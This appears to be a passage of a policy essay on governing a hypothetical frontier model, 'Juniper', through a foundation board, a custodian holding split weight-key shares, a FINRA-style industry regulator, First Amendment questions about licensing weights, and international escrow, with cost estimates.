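In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how courts might treat limits on AI development, Mark and Scher (2025) advise regulators to define what "entitlement" a developer has to its model and when it begins. Juniper's developer would know before it spent anything that it would earn a fee rather than own the model. A law that transferred existing models would be much harder to defend, because the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and the price of a leading model could be many billions of dollars. The weaker version is therefore more realistic for existing models.

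### What the custodian can see and refuse

A model needs its weights for every answer. If 1,000 copies of Juniper are running and each renews its permission daily, the custodian receives 1,000 requests a day, or about one every 86 seconds. A typical self-custody fund records fewer withdrawals than that, 973, in a whole year.

No employee could review each of these requests, so the custodian's software would answer them. People would be involved only when someone wanted to change the list of approved programs. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model's provider builds the approved program and sets the conditions for releasing the key. The foundation would have to set those conditions instead and check the program, which requires engineers who can read the developer's code.

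The lack of any public count of copies is harder to fix. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* mentions ways of watermarking weights so that an investigator can recognise a copy even after someone has modified it. The foundation could give each data centre's copy a different mark, which would show where a copy came from if it appeared online. This would deter some insiders, but a thief who ran Juniper privately would never have to show the copy to anyone.

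A custodian would have to follow valid instructions even if they were unwise. If four independent directors misjudge Juniper and vote to publish it, the custodian can check the votes, the signatures and the 60 days' notice, but if these are in order it must help release the weights. The arrangement could allow it to wait a few days and alert a regulator if it suspected forgery or believed the developer had deceived the directors. A full veto would go too far, because it would leave the final decision to a company that wasn't chosen for its judgement about AI.

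Two key shares also give less protection if one group controls both. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) compares a Chinese scheme for identifying the people behind AI agents with one in which several institutions would have to cooperate. It calls the independence of those institutions "institutional, not mathematical" because the state would in practice appoint them. At the Juniper Foundation, the board runs the security office and hires the custodian. A captured board could replace the custodian and then control both shares, so a regulator would have to approve the custodian's appointment and dismissal.

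### Whose interests the board would serve

A fund's directors serve investors who largely want the same thing. Someone with $1,000 in a fund and someone with $1 million both prefer higher returns and lower fees. But the people affected by Juniper want different things. If the board suspended Juniper for a week, that would hurt a hospital that relies on it and help a bank that criminals are using it to attack. A company in a country where the developer sells no access might gain most from open weights.

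Directors with a duty to "humanity" could defend almost any vote. A narrower duty would make their decisions easier to review. The foundation's charter could limit them to deciding whether a proposed use would create an unacceptable risk of severe harm, and leave prices, features and political controversies to the developer. The board would publish each vote and its reasons, except for details that would help an attacker. A state attorney general could sue if the board failed to consider that risk.

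Just Security, a law and policy site, has expressed concern that the release of a dangerous model now depends on the leaders of whichever laboratory builds it. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* also says that choices about the pace of AI should not belong to "any one lab, company, or special interest group". The same objection applies to a private board of seven. Its independent directors have less to gain from a release than the developer's managers do, but nobody elected them. It would be better for legislators to decide how much risk is acceptable and for the board to apply that limit to Juniper.

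The foundation also lacks investors who can withdraw. Juniper's customers can leave, but mostly for a cheaper or more capable model. If they leave after a suspension, they punish the board for being careful. A person whose bank account Juniper helped to empty may never have been a customer. Annual contract renewals and outside examinations would have to replace the pressure that redemptions put on a fund's adviser, and both are slower than redemptions.

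### The earlier failures, replayed

| Earlier failure | How Juniper's rules would help | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers replaced Continental's board seat by seat and sold its portfolio | Independent directors choose their own successors, and open-weight release needs 60 days' notice | Allies of the developer could take over the board gradually and then give valid orders |
| Nations Funds' directors exempted a favoured trader from a fee | Exemptions need three independent votes, and the board must publish them | The directors could approve and publish a bad exemption |
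| Luxalpha's custodian left the assets with Madoff's firm | The custodian may not pass its key share to the developer or the cloud company | The machines that run Juniper still hold usable weights |
| State Street hid a markup in its expenses | An outside examiner sees the custodian's costs and access logs | Small overcharges may not be worth anyone's time |
| BNY Mellon's pricing software and its backup failed together | A service already in use gets a week's extension if a key holder has an outage | The backup could share the same fault |
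| OpenAI's staff and investors brought back a dismissed chief executive | The foundation keeps the weights if it ends the contract | It may find nobody else able to run the model |

The rules would help most where one person or company previously did two jobs, as Madoff did, and least where everyone with authority agreed to a bad decision. The OpenAI case is probably the most serious of the six for Juniper, because the foundation depends on the developer's staff, as OpenAI's board did.

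### An industry regulator for AI

Someone would have to license Juniper's custodian and check that its directors were independent. For now, federal oversight of frontier models is improvised. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases using criteria it had not specified. By then, three states had passed laws on developers' safety frameworks.

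The proposal with the most momentum in mid-2026 was to copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that US brokerage firms must join. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine or expel them, under the SEC's supervision. In April, Thomas (2026) argued in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that competition pushes developers to cut safety work, and that compulsory membership would hold every rival to the same standard.

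Google adopted the structure in June, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). In July, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis called for such a body by the end of the year, and Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for one that would report to the SEC.

Thomas would make membership compulsory for any developer with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ calculations, and let a federal supervisor update that threshold. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, as at FINRA, which has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Member developers would elect the industry governors, while a new independent governor would need a majority of both the industry governors and the existing independent ones. Only the board could remove a governor, because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent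 agencies at will. Even models that developers used only internally would have to pass safety tests.

Such a body could examine the Juniper Foundation's board. Its inspectors could check directors' finances, read the briefings they received and confirm that each vote followed the rules. The federal supervisor should probably license the custodian, since the body is less suited to licensing an organization whose job is to refuse requests from the body's own members. Neither of Thomas's articles proposes a custodian for weights. Mutual funds offer no precedent for his plan, since the SEC regulates funds and their advisers directly.

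Thomas concedes that Bernard Madoff's fraud was a failure of this system, but expects a dozen AI developers to be easier to watch than 3,000 brokerage firms. He seems right that misconduct would be easier to detect. But, as he acknowledges, each of a dozen rich companies would have far more influence over its regulator than a typical brokerage firm has over FINRA.

Funding is also in dispute. Thomas would fund the body with a charge on companies that supply computing power, partly so that it could pay engineers about $1 million a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* would let the industry fund shared testing tools but not the standards that define "safe" and "tested". According to the paper, no institution, public or private, has yet evaluated frontier models at scale.

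That shortage matters whoever pays. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework that would make CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the check would depend on CAISI having enough staff. Under Juniper's rules, by contrast, the model stays locked until the board votes on a first release, so an understaffed board would delay that release instead of letting it go ahead unexamined.

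### Cato's objections

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that frontier models pose real risks that existing agencies are poorly equipped to evaluate. It bases its objection on the history of securities regulation. In 1934 Congress let the stock exchanges largely regulate themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door". After gaps appeared, Congress gave the SEC much more control in 1975, and a system designed for speed and industry expertise took on many of the delays of a federal agency.

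The institute thinks constitutional law would push an AI regulator the same way. Congress can't give a private body coercive power without government supervision. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. Blocking a frontier model could cost its developer billions of dollars, so courts would probably want a similar review, though more government review would make the private body slower.

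Cato would divide the work among several small evaluation bodies. One for cyberattacks might report to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks might report to the Department of Health and Human Services. The evaluation bodies could test models and recommend changes. Decisions to suspend or exclude a developer would stay with a government agency, or take effect only after a prompt independent review.

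This would suit the evaluators that Juniper's board hires, since nobody is expert in every kind of risk. It works less well for the final decision, because Juniper is one set of weights and somebody has to choose if the cybersecurity body approves an open-weight release and the biology body objects. The case for government review is also weaker when the developer has agreed by contract to obey a private board, but it becomes strong once a law makes the arrangement compulsory.

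### Whether licensing weights restricts speech

A developer that wanted to publish its weights could argue that a compulsory arrangement violated its First Amendment right to free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but still recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections.

Mark and Scher think courts would probably not protect weights as speech. They rely mainly on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case about a mathematician who needed a licence to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals court treated source code, which programmers read, as a way of expressing ideas, but did not extend this to object code, the version that instructs a machine. Mark and Scher argue that weights are closer to object code because nobody discusses trillions of numbers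 one by one. But the ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the comparison is imperfect because some researchers study weights to learn how models work. A release meant for them looks more like scientific communication.

Even if weights are speech, Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a licensing system with adequate procedures. The Supreme Court set out such procedures in a 1965 film censorship case, which required a censor to decide within a short, fixed time and go to court promptly to defend a refusal. Juniper's rule that silence blocks a first release would be vulnerable under that standard. A compulsory version would need a deadline, perhaps 90 days, after which the board would have to give reasons that a judge could review.

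Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect the methods for training a model, because people write them down and discuss them. A law that classified AI research as secret would have to meet a much stricter test than a restriction on weights, one that requires a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The government could therefore restrict Juniper's weights more easily than it could stop a former employee from explaining how to train a similar model.

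### Escrow between countries

Other governments might not trust an American foundation with a model that could threaten them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers an escrow, in which a neutral third party holds assets until agreed terms are met. The United States would deposit money or AI chips abroad and forfeit them if it used powerful AI to threaten another country's survival.

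They identify three difficulties. If the holder must return the deposit on a fixed date, the United States could wait until then before attacking. A deposit large enough to matter to a country that AI had made very rich might be more than any government would agree to risk today. Such a country might also take the deposit back by force. Patell and Guest suggest keeping chips in another country indefinitely and letting the United States use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise.

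Patell and Guest don't discuss depositing weights, which would make a worse pledge than chips because a country could keep a copy of Juniper's weights and lose nothing by forfeiting the deposit. One of the two key shares would be a better pledge, provided that no unencrypted copy of the weights existed. If an institution in another country held that share, neither government could run Juniper alone, but either could shut it down, even during an unrelated trade dispute. A foreign veto over a leading American model would be a large loss of sovereignty, of a kind that Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept at present.

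### Cost, delay and power

The foundation's $100 million a year is 2 percent of Juniper's revenue. At Thomas's figure of about $1 million per engineer, 40 evaluators would cost $40 million, leaving $60 million for the custodian, the auditors and the directors.

Delay would cost more than the fee. If the board's reviews delayed Juniper by an extra 30 days, the developer would forgo about $410 million in sales, which it might never recover if a rival's model was better by then. With the fee, the first-year cost would be about $510 million. The arrangement would roughly pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by half a percentage point. Nobody can measure such a change, and the gain would be smaller if a rival released a similar model the same month.

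Thieves would gain little from robbing the custodian, since one key share is useless alone. The evaluators are a bigger worry because adding 40 outsiders to the 50 people testing Juniper would nearly double the number who could be bribed or tricked. The outsiders should therefore use restricted software that does not let them copy the weights. The deposited training methods would also attract thieves, even if encrypted.

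The arrangement would also concentrate power. Three independent directors could keep a service with hundreds of millions of users switched off, and a single custodian that served every frontier developer could stop all their models within a day. A government that wanted to shut down a model, or use it secretly, would know whom to pressure. The danger would be smaller if developers used different custodians, and if each custodian had to tell the foundation's board about any government demand unless a court forbade it.

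However, a chief executive can now often make the same decisions with less notice and fewer witnesses. The Juniper Foundation's directors could make serious mistakes about hosted access or internal use, but they or their successors could correct many of them at the next vote. The board's most valuable power may be to delay an open-weight release, because that is the one decision a later vote could not reverse.
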